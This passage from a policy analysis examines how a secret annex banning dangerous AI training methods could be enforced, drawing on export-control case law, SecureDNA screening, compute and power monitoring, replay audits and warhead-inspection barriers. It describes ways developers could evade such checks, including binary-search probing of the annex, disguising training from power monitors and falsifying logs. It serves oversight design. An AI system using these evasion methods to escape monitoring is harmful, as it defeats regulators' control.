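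The public list of 2008 named baseball bats, cricket bats, golf clubs, lacrosse sticks and fishing rods, but not tennis racquets. Heinrich might have lost his racquets anyway, because the list was not exhaustive and security staff could refuse any article "over which they have concern". That discretion gives passengers no more warning than a secret list does. The main difference from a criminal conviction is that a refusal at the gate affects only what happens next, rather than punishing what somebody has already done.

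The European Commission's current rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), openly mark where restricted provisions apply. For example, the public section on airport identity cards ends by referring to "additional provisions" in a numbered but unpublished decision. Governments pass the relevant parts of that decision to airports and airlines, as ICAO's Annex 17 also requires. According to Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, one draft amendment to the decision stayed out of the public register but went to the European Parliament and the Council.

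A training law could use the same kind of signpost, but its position might reveal what the secret annex covers. If the only reference to the annex stood beside the clause on rewards, readers would know that the annex concerned rewards. The drafter could avoid this by putting an identical reference after every clause, including those on data, model design and computation, whether or not the annex covered them.

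The EU's split between public and secret airport security rules works because passengers only have to know what they may not carry, while airport staff have to know how to search for it. An AI developer would have to obey the secret details, so the EU model is better suited to restricting access to inspectors' instructions than to developers' duties.

### Standards that bind only the companies that can read them

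A dispute over cigarette testing makes a restricted annex somewhat easier to defend legally in Europe. An EU directive limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide in cigarette smoke, and requires laboratories to measure them by international standards that the EU has not published in its official journal. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation wanted the authorities to use another method, which it thought better reflected how people smoke.

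In 2022 the EU's highest court held that the cigarette standards bound manufacturers, because they could get the official text from national standards bodies, but did not bind the public generally (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Filter cigarettes*, 2022). By analogy, an annex might bind a laboratory that holds an official copy, even though nobody else can read it. The analogy is imperfect, because any manufacturer could obtain the cigarette standards, whereas an AI agency would choose who could read the annex.

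The court returned to the dispute in April 2026 and held that the foundation must have access to the standards that is "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory", according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026). But because the foundation had already seen the standards, it could not insist on a different method, even though they had not been officially published.

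The general public could never read a restricted annex. A court might excuse that for security reasons, which were absent in the cigarette case, but European law has been moving towards openness. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that safety standards for toys form part of EU law and that the Commission should have recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

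### One hundred riflescopes

In 2007 Doli Pulungan tried to export 100 Leupold riflescopes from the United States to Indonesia without a licence. The US Munitions List, a public regulation, requires a licence for riflescopes "manufactured to military specifications" but doesn't name models. The State Department had decided that this model qualified and told the manufacturer in 2003, but never published the decision.

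At the trial, an official testified that the department had classified the scope as military. He would not say which specifications the scope met or why, and the prosecutor did not produce the decision. The judge told the jury to accept the classification as a matter of law. The jury convicted Pulungan, and the judge sentenced him to 48 months in prison.

The Seventh Circuit reversed the conviction in 2009. Easterbrook (2009), in *United States of America v. Doli Syarief Pulungan*, compared the State Department's claim with tactics "usually associated with totalitarian régimes". An unnamed official had applied unspecified criteria, put the result in a desk drawer and taken it out only for a criminal trial. He said that "Government must operate through public laws and regulations". Secrecy News (2009) quoted the policy scholar Gerald Epstein, who thought the ruling could be "a very big deal"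 for secret law in general.

The court reversed on a narrower ground. The government had conceded that it had to prove Pulungan knew the scopes needed a licence, and failed to prove it. It showed that he had lied to business associates about the number and destination of the scopes, and had planned to route them through Saudi Arabia. But he did this because he believed the United States still had an arms embargo on Indonesia, which had ended two years earlier. Easterbrook held that trying to evade an embargo that no longer existed didn't amount to knowingly breaking the licensing rule.

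A secret training ban would often fail in the same way. If an engineer at the cooking website hid a brevity reward from the company's lawyers because she feared a copyright claim, her secrecy would prove that she had a guilty conscience, but not that she knew about the ban.

Easterbrook suggested that the department add to the regulation every riflescope it had tested and found to be military, introduced by the words "including but not limited to". Exporters would have notice of the listed models, and the general description would still cover the rest.

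The suggestion works for riflescopes because a scope's model number doesn't teach anyone to build it. In a training ban, each listed item would describe a dangerous method. An agency could still list the methods that are already widely known, where the reconstruction test shows little uplift, and rely on the general wording to cover the others. Developers would then have clear notice of the best-known dangerous methods, though a careful reader could infer something from the omissions about what the agency considers secret.

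### The phase shifters

Zhen Zhou Wu and Yufeng Wei ran Chitron, a company that bought electronic parts from American suppliers and shipped them to China. A jury convicted them of many export offenses, including two counts each for sending phase shifters, a kind of microchip, that officials said were on the Munitions List. The trial judge sentenced Wu to 97 months and Wei to 36.

They argued that the relevant entry on the Munitions List was too vague, since an ordinary person wouldn't recognise a phase shifter as a military item. The First Circuit disagreed in 2013, for reasons that a drafter of a training ban could use:

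- Courts apply a looser test to economic regulation, because businesses can be expected to study the law before they act. Chitron had over 200 employees and sought military customers.
- A manufacturer unsure about an item could ask the State Department for an advance ruling, an official answer before it risks breaking the law.
- The statute punished only wilful violations, so an honest mistake was not a crime.
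- The defendants had been warned. Price quotations from suppliers said that the parts were subject to export control, and Chitron's staff repeatedly raised the need for licences. When one manager pressed the point, Wu replied, "I'm not afraid to go to jail. Are you?"

Pulungan had received no such warnings. Both exporters had hidden what they were doing, but Chitron's concealment concerned the export licences that the law required.

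Even so, the First Circuit threw out both phase-shifter counts. When Chitron exported the parts in June 2006, no official ruling had placed them on the Munitions List. The Commerce Department had treated them as civilian goods with possible military uses, while a Defense Department committee had privately told the manufacturer that they should be under military control. The State Department ruled on one part 18 months after the exports. It never formally ruled on the other and only certified its status to the trial court. The trial judge nevertheless told the jury not to question the State Department's view. Lynch held that the government "may not decide for itself" that a defendant's past conduct was illegal.

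The other export counts survived. They involved converters that the Commerce Department's public list covered if they could operate between −55 and 125 degrees Celsius. A juror could check the manufacturer's data sheet against the rule. Few features of a training configuration are as easy to check against a rule, although the amount of computation and the date of a run might be.

An agency should therefore date each annex entry and never apply one to an earlier run. Lynch distinguished the case from older ones in which officials had made their decision before the defendant acted, and the jury only had to find that the decision existed. With a dated annex, the jury might likewise only have to find that the entry existed. But if the developer couldn't have learned of the entry, Easterbrook's objection to rules kept in desk drawers would still apply.

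### When unpublished rules can bind someone

In the 1935 case *Panama Refining*, the US government discovered that an executive order had accidentally deleted the rule it was enforcing against oil producers. Nobody had noticed because there was no official place to look up current rules. Later that year, Congress created the Federal Register, a daily official publication for rules and notices.

Under a later statute, section 552(a)(1) of title 5 of the US Code, an agency that fails to publish a rule there may not hold it against a person, except to the extent that the person has "actual and timely notice of the terms" (text as reproduced by the Department of the Interior). According to a Department of Justice guide, a challenge can also fail if the person can't show that the lack of publication caused harm.

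For a training ban, *actual* notice would mean that the developer knew, not just that it could have found out. *Timely* notice has to arrive while the developer can still comply, so a letter on day 20 of a 30-day run could cover only the last ten days. The notice also has to convey the rule's *terms*, so a warning about "concerns with your training methods" would probably be too vague.

This statute doesn't cover properly classified material, which another part of the same section exempts. A developer faced with a classified annex would have to rely on the Constitution instead.

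The Ninth Circuit considered that situation in *Gilmore v. Gonzales* (2006). John Gilmore, an internet entrepreneur, had refused to show identification at an airport and sued over the government's identification policy, which was in a secret security directive. The judges read the government's secret material privately, without showing it to Gilmore. They ruled against him because airline staff had told him what he had to do, and the requirement was also posted on a sign. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, emphasises that the judges also relied on the policy not being a criminal law. When Gilmore asked the Supreme Court to review the case, the government's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* (Clement, Keisler and colleagues, 2006) argued that "oral instructions" had given him actual notice. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

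An agency could likewise tell the cooking website "Do not reward brevity" without showing it the annex. *Gilmore* suggests that this instruction could support a civil penalty, though whether it could support a prison sentence is less certain. The agency should put the instruction in writing to avoid later disputes about what an official said.

### Secret evidence at a criminal trial

Someone charged with a crime in the United States has a right to a public trial before a jury, which has to decide every element of the offence. If one element is that the developer used a banned configuration, the prosecutor has to describe that configuration in court. Defendants in spying cases used to exploit public trials by threatening to reveal secrets unless the government dropped the charges, a tactic known as greymail.

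Congress responded in 1980 with the Classified Information Procedures Act, which works roughly as follows:

1. The government gives the defence the classified material it is entitled to, under an order not to disclose it. It may first ask the judge, in private, for permission to remove details or provide a summary.
2. The defence lists any classified information it expects to reveal at the trial.
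3. The judge decides, if necessary in a closed hearing, what is relevant and admissible.
4. The government may offer a summary or an admission of certain facts in place of the secret. The judge accepts it only if the defendant can make substantially the same defence with it.
5. If the judge rejects the substitute and the attorney general still objects to disclosure, the defence may not reveal the secret, but the judge normally dismisses the charge or gives the defendant some other remedy.

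Suppose the cooking website is on trial for using a brevity reward, and the prosecutor proposes to tell the jury only that it used "a reward listed in the annex". This might be fair if the website's whole defence is that someone else started the run. But if the website says that it rewarded tidy layout and the recipes just happened to get shorter, the jury can't judge that claim without knowing what the annex forbids. The judge would probably reject the substitute wording, and the government would have to reveal the entry or risk losing the case.

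The Act thus helps the government protect secret facts, but it doesn't authorise crimes with secret definitions. It also covers only information that the government has formally decided to protect for national security reasons, so a training statute should specify that annex entries qualify. In Pulungan's case, Easterbrook observed that the defence demanded a fully public trial and the prosecutor demanded total secrecy, and that both ignored the Act's "statutory middle ground".

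AI cases would be easier than spying cases in one respect, because the developer already knows how it trained its model and would learn little from evidence about its own run. The danger is that someone else in the courtroom would leak the method. If 30 jurors, lawyers, experts and court staff learned it, and each independently had a 0.5% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.995^30, or about 14%.

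Congress could avoid most of this by making it a crime to disobey an order or depart from an approved plan. The jury would need to see the order and the training logs, but not the reasons for the ban. The developer might argue that the order was unjustified. In *Yakus* (1944), the Supreme Court let Congress keep such challenges to wartime price controls out of criminal trials and require that they be brought in a separate court by a short deadline. But in *Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), it held that the government can't use an administrative order to prove a crime if the defendant never had a meaningful chance to have a court review it. A training statute would therefore need to give developers a prompt appeal to a court that can read the annex.

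### What outsiders may see

People who are not accused of anything have much weaker rights to see a restricted rule or the evidence behind it. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, one of the groups that challenged the nuclear security rule, also opposed a storage site for used fuel at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. In 2006 it won a ruling that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack there. The agency then concluded that even a severe plausible attack would expose the nearest resident to less than 5 rem, but it kept the attack scenarios secret.

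San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace asked to examine the withheld information in a closed hearing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused, saying that the risks outweighed any benefit even with an order against disclosure. *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Thomas, 2011) upheld the refusal. No statute required a closed hearing, so the agency could decide whether to hold one, even if the group's lawyer and expert had the right security clearances.

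The group did get a list of the documents the agency had relied on and the legal grounds for withholding them, and it could submit its own information. But when it tried to argue that the agency had overlooked a credible attack, the agency refused a hearing on that claim because it would have required disclosing which attacks the agency had considered.

Citizens who believed a training annex was too weak would face the same obstacle. They could send the agency evidence about a dangerous method, but they might never learn whether the annex already covered it. If Congress wants outsiders with clearances to have a right to a closed hearing, it has to say so in the statute.

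### Matching remedies to defects

Lawyers have proposed or tried several ways to make secret rules fairer, and each deals with a different defect:

| Remedy | Defect it cures | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Advance ruling or written notice | The developer can't tell that its run is banned | The answer may reveal the method |
| Cleared defence counsel | The defence can't challenge secret evidence | The lawyer may be unable to discuss it with the client |
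| Special advocate | Nobody on the developer's side can see the evidence | The developer doesn't choose or instruct the advocate in the usual way |
| Independent reviewer | The annex grows beyond the public clause, or officials apply it selectively | The developer still has no notice |
| Expiry date | The rule stays secret after secrecy has stopped being useful | Developers still can't read it before then |
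| Civil penalty | Someone may go to prison over a rule they couldn't read | A fine also requires fair notice |

Courts have not consistently required cleared counsel. In 2004 the D.C. Circuit heard from foreign pilots who had lost their US licences on security grounds and complained that they had no meaningful notice of the evidence against them. The judges read the classified file without the pilots and ruled for the government. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit demanded more in the case of a charity whose assets the Treasury had frozen. It held that the Treasury should have tried to reduce the unfairness, for example by providing an unclassified summary or letting a cleared lawyer see the file, but found that the failure had not changed the outcome. The charity was the target of the government's action, which gave it a stronger claim than the citizens' group at Diablo Canyon.

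Britain has used special advocates since the late 1990s, first in immigration cases that involve national security. The advocate is a cleared lawyer who reads the secret evidence and argues for the affected person, but normally can't speak to that person about the case afterwards. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights held that detainees must know enough of the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions. AI developers could often give such instructions, because they can explain their training run in full before the advocate reads the secret annex. They would find it harder to help the advocate challenge the agency's evidence that the method is dangerous, because they wouldn't have seen it. Britain doesn't use this procedure to convict people of crimes.

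An independent reviewer can look at the whole annex, while a judge usually sees only the entry in dispute. A reviewer could notice that the agency had refused a method to three small companies and allowed it to a large one. The reviewer would need the power to publish such findings as well as to strike out entries, since a private complaint to the agency might change nothing.

An expiry date can also make a trial easier. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so if an agency expects a method to be public within 18 months, prosecutors could wait until then to bring charges and try the case in open court. The agency would still need to stop the developer immediately, and waiting would not excuse a lack of notice at the time of the run.

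Civil penalties are less severe than criminal ones, but they still require fair notice. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside a fine of about $1.24 million on ABC and its affiliated stations for an episode with brief nudity, because the broadcasting regulator had changed its policy on such scenes after the episode aired. A civil case can also require a jury. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury trial when the government seeks civil fines.

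A stop order raises the fewest difficulties because the developer reads it before having to obey it, but it can't undo a dangerous training run that has already finished.

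## Checking a training run against a restricted rule

The most useful check comes before training starts. The developer files its training plan and asks whether it may go ahead. The agency has to answer without describing the banned method, and then confirm that the developer followed the plan.

### Asking before the run

The EU already makes developers report some training in advance, although it doesn't decide whether they may proceed. The European Commission tells providers to estimate a model's total computation before the main training run. If the estimate reaches the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure and explaining how they calculated it. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe things like data and training techniques, but only when they want to argue that the model shouldn't count as a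 systemic risk.

If the Commission plans to reject those arguments, it sends the provider a draft decision and lets the provider respond. The Commission gives reasons in its final decision. The provider's legal duties continue in the meantime.

An advance ruling would need a much fuller filing. The cooking website would submit its data sources, reward code, model design, order of stages and computing budget. It would also submit a hash of each document, a short code that changes if anyone alters the document, so an inspector could later detect a substitution. An automated check could screen the plans so that cleared staff read only the ones it flagged. Those staff should not come from competing developers, because the filings would contain trade secrets.

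The run couldn't start until the agency answered, so the agency needs a deadline, such as 30 days. Treating a missed deadline as approval could let a dangerous run through when the agency has a backlog, but treating it as refusal would let the agency block a project without explaining why. One compromise is to keep the run on hold but let the developer go straight to court.

The agency should also send all its answers on a fixed day. Otherwise, if harmless plans usually clear in three days and the website's plan takes 25, the delay suggests that the plan contains something close to a secret entry.

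The wording of a refusal matters even more:

- "Refused because stage three rewards brevity" reveals the cause.
- "Stage three refused" tells the website where to look.
- "Plan refused" reveals the least, but a careless developer may waste months changing the wrong part.

When the agency refuses a plan, it could also offer an alternative, such as permission to use the test cooks' verdicts as the reward. The website could then continue its work, though it would get a hint by comparing the two rewards. The agency would put its full reasons in a restricted file for the court. If it issued EU-style draft decisions, a developer could read a draft refusal, withdraw the plan and file another, so every draft should count as an answer.

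An approval should cover only the plan as filed. The Commission can reverse a favourable decision if the facts change substantially or the provider's information was incomplete or misleading, and a ruling on a training run could be reversed on the same grounds.

### How SecureDNA compares two secrets

The automated part of an advance ruling could be a sealed check that compares a developer's plan with a secret list and returns only a result. Biologists already use something similar. Companies that make DNA to order need to know whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus, but customers want to keep their orders private, and a public list of the worst sequences could help an attacker.

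SecureDNA, a free screening service launched in late 2022, is meant to protect both secrets. It works as follows, according to Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*:

1. The DNA maker's software splits the order into short, overlapping pieces.
2. It disguises each piece and sends it to several key servers, which scramble it with a secret key but can't read it.
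3. The software removes the disguise, leaving a scrambled code, and sends this to a database of hazards scrambled with the same key.
4. The database looks for identical codes and replies "accepted", "alert" or "denied". It also returns a signed, dated receipt that identifies the version of the list.

The key servers receive no information about the contents of the order. The database can detect the order's length and which scrambled entries it matched, but can't read the order or the hazards. The DNA maker learns the result, with more detail if the match is with a hazard that is already public. No key server holds the whole key, and in the paper's example, using it requires any three of the five servers.

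The prototype cost about $8,000 a year to run and could screen 10 billion DNA letters in that time. When Baum and colleagues tested it on 67 million letters from real orders, over 99% of the sequences passed.

An AI agency could issue a similar receipt to prove that a developer had checked a particular plan against the annex as it stood on a particular day. This would help if the agency later added an entry. The agency could also give researchers with permits for small experiments exemption tokens like SecureDNA's, which let authorised laboratories order listed sequences.

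SecureDNA's matching is harder to copy for training plans. It finds only exact matches, so its designers add predicted variants of some hazards to the list in advance. Training plans, unlike DNA, have no fixed alphabet, so "reward short recipes" and "penalise long recipes" would produce unrelated codes even though they mean the same thing. The agency would need a standard form with fixed choices for details such as what the reward measures.

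A standard form also makes guessing easier. There are about 10^18 possible DNA sequences of 30 letters. A form with six questions and ten choices for each can be filled out in only a million ways, and a computer could quickly try them all if nothing limited the number of checks.

SecureDNA does limit them, but its first limits had a flaw. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) found that the servers could not reliably tell who was contacting them. If a DNA maker connected to a corrupted server, an attacker could pose as that DNA maker and get round the limits. The attack did not break the encryption. Version 1.1.0 of the software fixed the identity check.

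SecureDNA's team told Sherman and colleagues that keeping the list secret was not very important, partly because most of the hazards, apart from a few newly discovered ones, are already public. A restricted AI annex would consist mostly of hazards that aren't public, so the same flaw would matter more there. SecureDNA also can't stop someone from using a laboratory that doesn't screen, or from buying a DNA synthesiser for less than $50,000.

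### Banknote detectors and nuclear questions

Some printers and image programs contain a hidden detector that recognises banknotes. According to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, the G10 central bank governors authorised work on the technology in 2000, and manufacturers adopted it voluntarily. A user who tries to copy a protected note gets a refusal and a link to the rules on reproducing money. The system doesn't track users, so the central banks learn nothing about them.

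Software companies know little more about the detector than their customers do. Murdoch (2004) noted in *Software Detection of Currency* that even the developers of programs that include the detector didn't know how it worked. CBS News reported that Adobe, at the bankers' request, didn't mention the detector in Photoshop's instructions, and acknowledged it only after a customer complained online about an image of a $20 bill.

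Governments were just as guarded. A confidential US draft, *Basic statement about companies deploying CDS*, prepared officials to say that they did not name the participating companies or comment on confidential banknote features.

But anyone with the software could test it privately as often as they liked. In 2002 Markus Kuhn experimented with a colour copier and found a pattern of small circles that made it refuse banknotes. By testing many images, Murdoch could also learn which parts of a note set off the newer software detector (Murdoch, 2006, *Software detection of banknote images*). If an agency gave developers a program containing its annex, they could run the same kind of experiments on it, so the check should run on computers the agency controls.

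The hidden detector also could not recognise when a user had permission. The Register's *Adobe anti-counterfeiting code trips up kosher users* (2004) quotes a designer whom Photoshop blocked despite his written authorisation from the Bank of England.

A third approach is to give the developer a less sensitive version of the secret. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, an AI system that sorts content, to detect conversations about building nuclear weapons. It had developed the classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. The NNSA spent a year testing Anthropic's models in a secure environment, then wrote a list of warning signs that it could lawfully share with the company, while the more sensitive knowledge behind the list stayed classified.

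Anthropic had to keep its users' conversations private from the NNSA, so it wrote hundreds of artificial ones, ran them through the classifier and sent the agency the results. The NNSA checked whether the labels were right. The classifier flagged 94.8% of the concerning examples and none of the harmless ones, but in real use it wrongly flagged some discussions of Middle East news.

This approach can recognise a dangerous request in unfamiliar words, which exact matching can't do. An agency could similarly train a classifier to read whole training plans, so developers wouldn't need to fill in a rigid form. But Anthropic did receive the list of warning signs. Useful warning signs for nuclear weapons could be more detailed than public knowledge without revealing a weapon design, whereas almost any useful warning sign for the brevity reward would reveal the method.

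### How ten answers reveal a secret number

Even if nobody outside the agency sees the list, developers can work out what it bans from the agency's answers. Suppose the cooking website's developers can set the weight of brevity in its reward to any of 1,024 levels, and the annex bans everything above a secret cut-off. They file a plan at level 512. If the agency refuses it, the cut-off must be lower, so they try 256. If the agency approves that, they try 384. As with the questions about the draft treaty's banned research, each answer halves the range, so ten answers find the cut-off exactly.

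Here the researcher asks only about ordinary training plans, whereas under the treaty the researcher had to ask about whole groups of configurations, and an agency could forbid such questions.

The agency can slow the search in several ways:

| Rule for the check | What a searcher can learn |
|---|---|
| Unlimited plans, immediate answers | The exact cut-off, after ten plans |
| One plan a month | The exact cut-off, after ten months |
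| Three plans at once, every month | The exact cut-off, after five months |
| Three plans in total | A range of 128 levels |
| Three plans in total for each of four companies that share answers | The exact cut-off |
| Cut-off lowered to the nearest multiple of 64 | The published boundary, after four plans, but not where the danger starts within the next 64 levels |

A monthly limit may be enough for a secret that rivals will discover within a few months anyway. It works less well if developers can file several plans at once. Three plans at different levels divide the range into four parts, so five rounds are enough to identify one level out of 1,024 (4^5).

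A total limit works only if the agency knows who is asking. Four companies with the same owner should share one allowance, so the agency would have to check ownership as well as passwords. It could still miss independent companies that secretly compare answers.

Lowering the cut-off to a round number is one way to make the answer deliberately coarse. It protects the secret permanently but bans up to 63 harmless levels. The agency should also avoid giving scores. If it described a plan as "87% similar to a prohibited configuration", one or two filings might reveal as much as ten would with yes-or-no answers.

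Random wrong answers would be a poor defence. A false approval could permit a dangerous run, and if the agency randomised its answer to each filing, a developer could file the same plan repeatedly and take the most common answer as the correct one. It would be safer for the agency to occasionally refuse a plan that the rule allows and repeat the refusal whenever that plan is refiled, though this would be unfair to the developers affected.

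Logging can expose a search, since a reviewer who sees plans at levels 512, 256 and 384 will recognise the pattern, but the agency must be able to read the plans. If the system hid them, as SecureDNA hides orders from its servers, the agency could count the plans but would have trouble noticing that they were closing in on a particular level. For a training ban, it seems better to let a few cleared staff read the log. SecureDNA's operators told Sherman and colleagues that they also rely on monitoring for unusual behaviour, although the project's main technical document doesn't mention it.

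The agency could also make guessing riskier by requiring a company officer to certify that the company has the budget for each plan and intends to carry it out. A false certificate would be an offence that prosecutors could prove without revealing the annex.

### Checking that the developer ran the approved plan

A developer could get approval for one training plan and run another. The easiest records to check are those of the computing. Cloud providers already record which chips a customer used, for how long, and with how much power and network capacity, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). These records show roughly when a run happened and how large it was, but they are less informative when a developer splits the work between providers.

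A training run's compute total can also leave out the computation that matters most. Developers often train a separate reward model to score the main model's output, and the European Commission lets them exclude the reward model's computation from the total.

An inspector has to read the code and training logs to check the reward. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to test whether such records are genuine. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model during training, and inspectors would later repeat parts of the run to see whether the training the developer reported produces the next snapshot from the one before it.

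Researchers have built small versions of the repetition step. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested one for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further. The provider records every training step, regularly saves the full training state, and seals these records with hashes so that it can't change them later. Once the records are sealed, the auditor chooses steps at random, reruns them from the nearest saved state and compares the results.

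An auditor who samples ten steps from a 200-step run has a 5% chance of picking at least one altered step if the provider altered one, about 23% if it altered five, and about 41% if it altered ten. The auditor would have to sample 74 steps for a 90% chance of picking at least one of five altered steps.

A prohibited reward should be easier to catch, because a developer would normally use it throughout a stage of training. If the brevity reward affected 100 of the 200 steps, a sample of ten would include at least one of them 99.9% of the time. The auditor would still have to recognise the reward. If test cooks gave the scores, nobody could rerun their judgments, but the auditor could check whether shorter recipes had suspiciously high scores.

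Xia and colleagues also tried to save time by sampling unusual-looking steps more often. This cut the audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests, but lengthened it by 38% in another, where the altered steps didn't look unusual. They set the sample sizes using what they knew about the cheating, which a real auditor wouldn't know. The auditor also had to see the model and the data. Their prototype checked a model with 7 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model.

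A replay confirms only that the developer followed its declared plan, so a run that follows a dangerous plan will still pass. The agency therefore needs the advance ruling as well as the replay.

Inspectors can reveal the annex's contents through their behaviour. If they spend three days on the code that measures recipe length and ten minutes on everything else, the website's engineers will notice. Inspectors should ask every developer the same questions, copy the same set of records and study them elsewhere.

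Staff may know about violations that no log shows. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list six ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI: whistleblower programmes, interviews, security features in chips, devices that monitor the traffic between chips, physical sensors and national intelligence. They consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but think developers could probably evade the chip-based and sensor-based methods until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to the company.

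An engineer who hasn't read a restricted annex can't recognise a reward it prohibits. The law should instead call for staff to report any departure from the filed plan, because they can recognise one without knowing why it matters. They would need a confidential channel to the agency, since a public complaint might describe the method.

### Proofs and power meters

Cryptographers are working on proofs that would let a developer show a claim is true without handing over the model. Proving the whole training process is still far too slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one earlier system needed about 15 minutes for each training step of a modest image-recognition network. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years to prove.

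Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by proving a property of the finished model instead. The developer first commits to a set of weights that it can't later swap. The auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves how well those weights perform on them. Proving the main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor could check the proof in less than half a second.

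The cooking website could use such a proof to show that its model keeps allergy warnings in recipes chosen by the agency. The proof would not show which reward produced the model. The website would also see the test recipes, so if they were all cakes, it would learn where the agency expected trouble.

Power meters are meant to catch undeclared runs. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single AI chip and recorded its normal, permitted work. A monitor then flagged anything that differed from that recording. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among other work, typically within three seconds. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, a rate that would add up quickly across thousands of chips. If someone corrupted the original recording, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign of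 a fault.

A power meter for a whole data centre would be easier to install than a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this idea on simulated data. The method found at least 96% of undisguised training runs. Against the most effective disguise tested, it still caught at least 87% within a day. In small experiments, that disguise required 93% to 267% more computation for the same result. Nobody has yet tested the method on measurements from a real data centre, and other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm could trigger a false detection.

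Software readings from the chips are another option. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tested them on 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised as something else. Overall accuracy was about 98%, but it fell to 43–87% on the hardest disguised cases.

None of these methods can distinguish a brevity reward from the cooks' verdicts, so they are useful mainly for finding runs that the developer never filed. An unfiled run would itself be an offence under a law requiring approval.

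### Borrowing from warhead inspection

Arms-control experts have worked on a related problem for decades. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead before its owner dismantles it, but the owner can't reveal the design. In the late 1990s the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on equipment with an information barrier. Inside a closed system, a detector measures the object's radiation and a computer compares the measurements with agreed limits, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. The inspector sees only a green or red light, which shows whether the object is within those limits.

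Both sides have to trust the equipment. The owner worries that it records the design, while the inspector worries that the owner has rigged the light. One remedy is to build several identical machines and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method in which the detector never records the secret in readable form. Suppose a genuine warhead adds 300 counts to a detector. The owner secretly loads the detector with 700 counts beforehand, so a genuine warhead brings the total to 1,000. The inspector sees 1,000 and learns nothing about the 300. A fake that adds 200 counts would give 900. To stop the owner from loading a false number, the inspector decides at random which detectors to use on the object and which on a warhead already known to be genuine.

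A training check could use the simpler kind of barrier. The agency would load the annex into a sealed computer, and the developer would load its reward code and logs. The computer would show "match" or "no match" and erase everything else. The barrier would have to protect both sides' secrets, unlike in a warhead inspection, where the inspector has no secret list. The agency should also limit how often a developer may use the computer, because each result gives the developer more information about the annex.

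The larger difference is that inspectors can measure radiation from the warhead itself, but for a training run they would rely on logs written by the developer. They can use a barrier to confirm that a set of files contains no prohibited reward, but not that the files describe the real run. To check that, they would also have to replay samples of the run, which they could do inside the same sealed system.

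### Which choices leave evidence

The parts of a training configuration differ greatly in how easy they are to check:

| Feature | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of computation | Chip records, bills and power readings | A developer can split a run between providers |
| Model design | Code and the finished weights | The developer may hand over a different model |
| Data | Stored files, hashes and sampled batches | The developer can delete files, and the finished model may not reveal what they contained |
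| Order of stages | Dated copies of the model | Little remains if the developer keeps only the final version |
| Reward | Code, scores and replayed steps | Power readings don't show it, and inspectors can't replay human judgments |
| Purpose | Messages, plans and testimony | The same technical records can fit an innocent purpose |

Enforcing a ban on a dangerous reward therefore depends heavily on records that the developer controls. The law should make it an offence to destroy these records or fail to keep them, so that a developer can't evade the ban by deleting the evidence.

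### What the White House accord's auditors could check

Six companies have already agreed to let outsiders examine some of their controls. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They are due to hire outside auditors by December 31, and control standards and board reviews have dates in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

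The auditors could check a good deal without a secret list. They could sample large training runs and check whether each had a written plan, whether somebody with authority approved it, whether the logs match it and whether the board heard about any departures from the plan. They could also test whether engineers can start a large run without approval. To look for prohibited methods, they would need a ban, access to its annex and staff who can judge a training configuration.

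The accord doesn't create an offence. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, at the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding. Even a binding accord with six companies would not cover a small developer that fine-tunes somebody else's model.

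The auditors may also lack independence, since the companies will hire them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, although Desai's firm sells AI assurance and so has a commercial interest in the answer. A government inspector could repeat a random sample of the audits and compare the findings.

Auditors could make a future ban easier to enforce by having companies seal and keep their training records now. An inspector who arrives in 2028 with a new annex can't replay a run from 2027 if the developer has deleted the saved states. The annex couldn't fairly make the old run a crime, but the records might show which existing models came from a method the agency has since judged dangerous.

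## A worked draft, from public clause to enforcement

Method M is an invented and harmless way to train a recipe model. It combines three ordinary settings:

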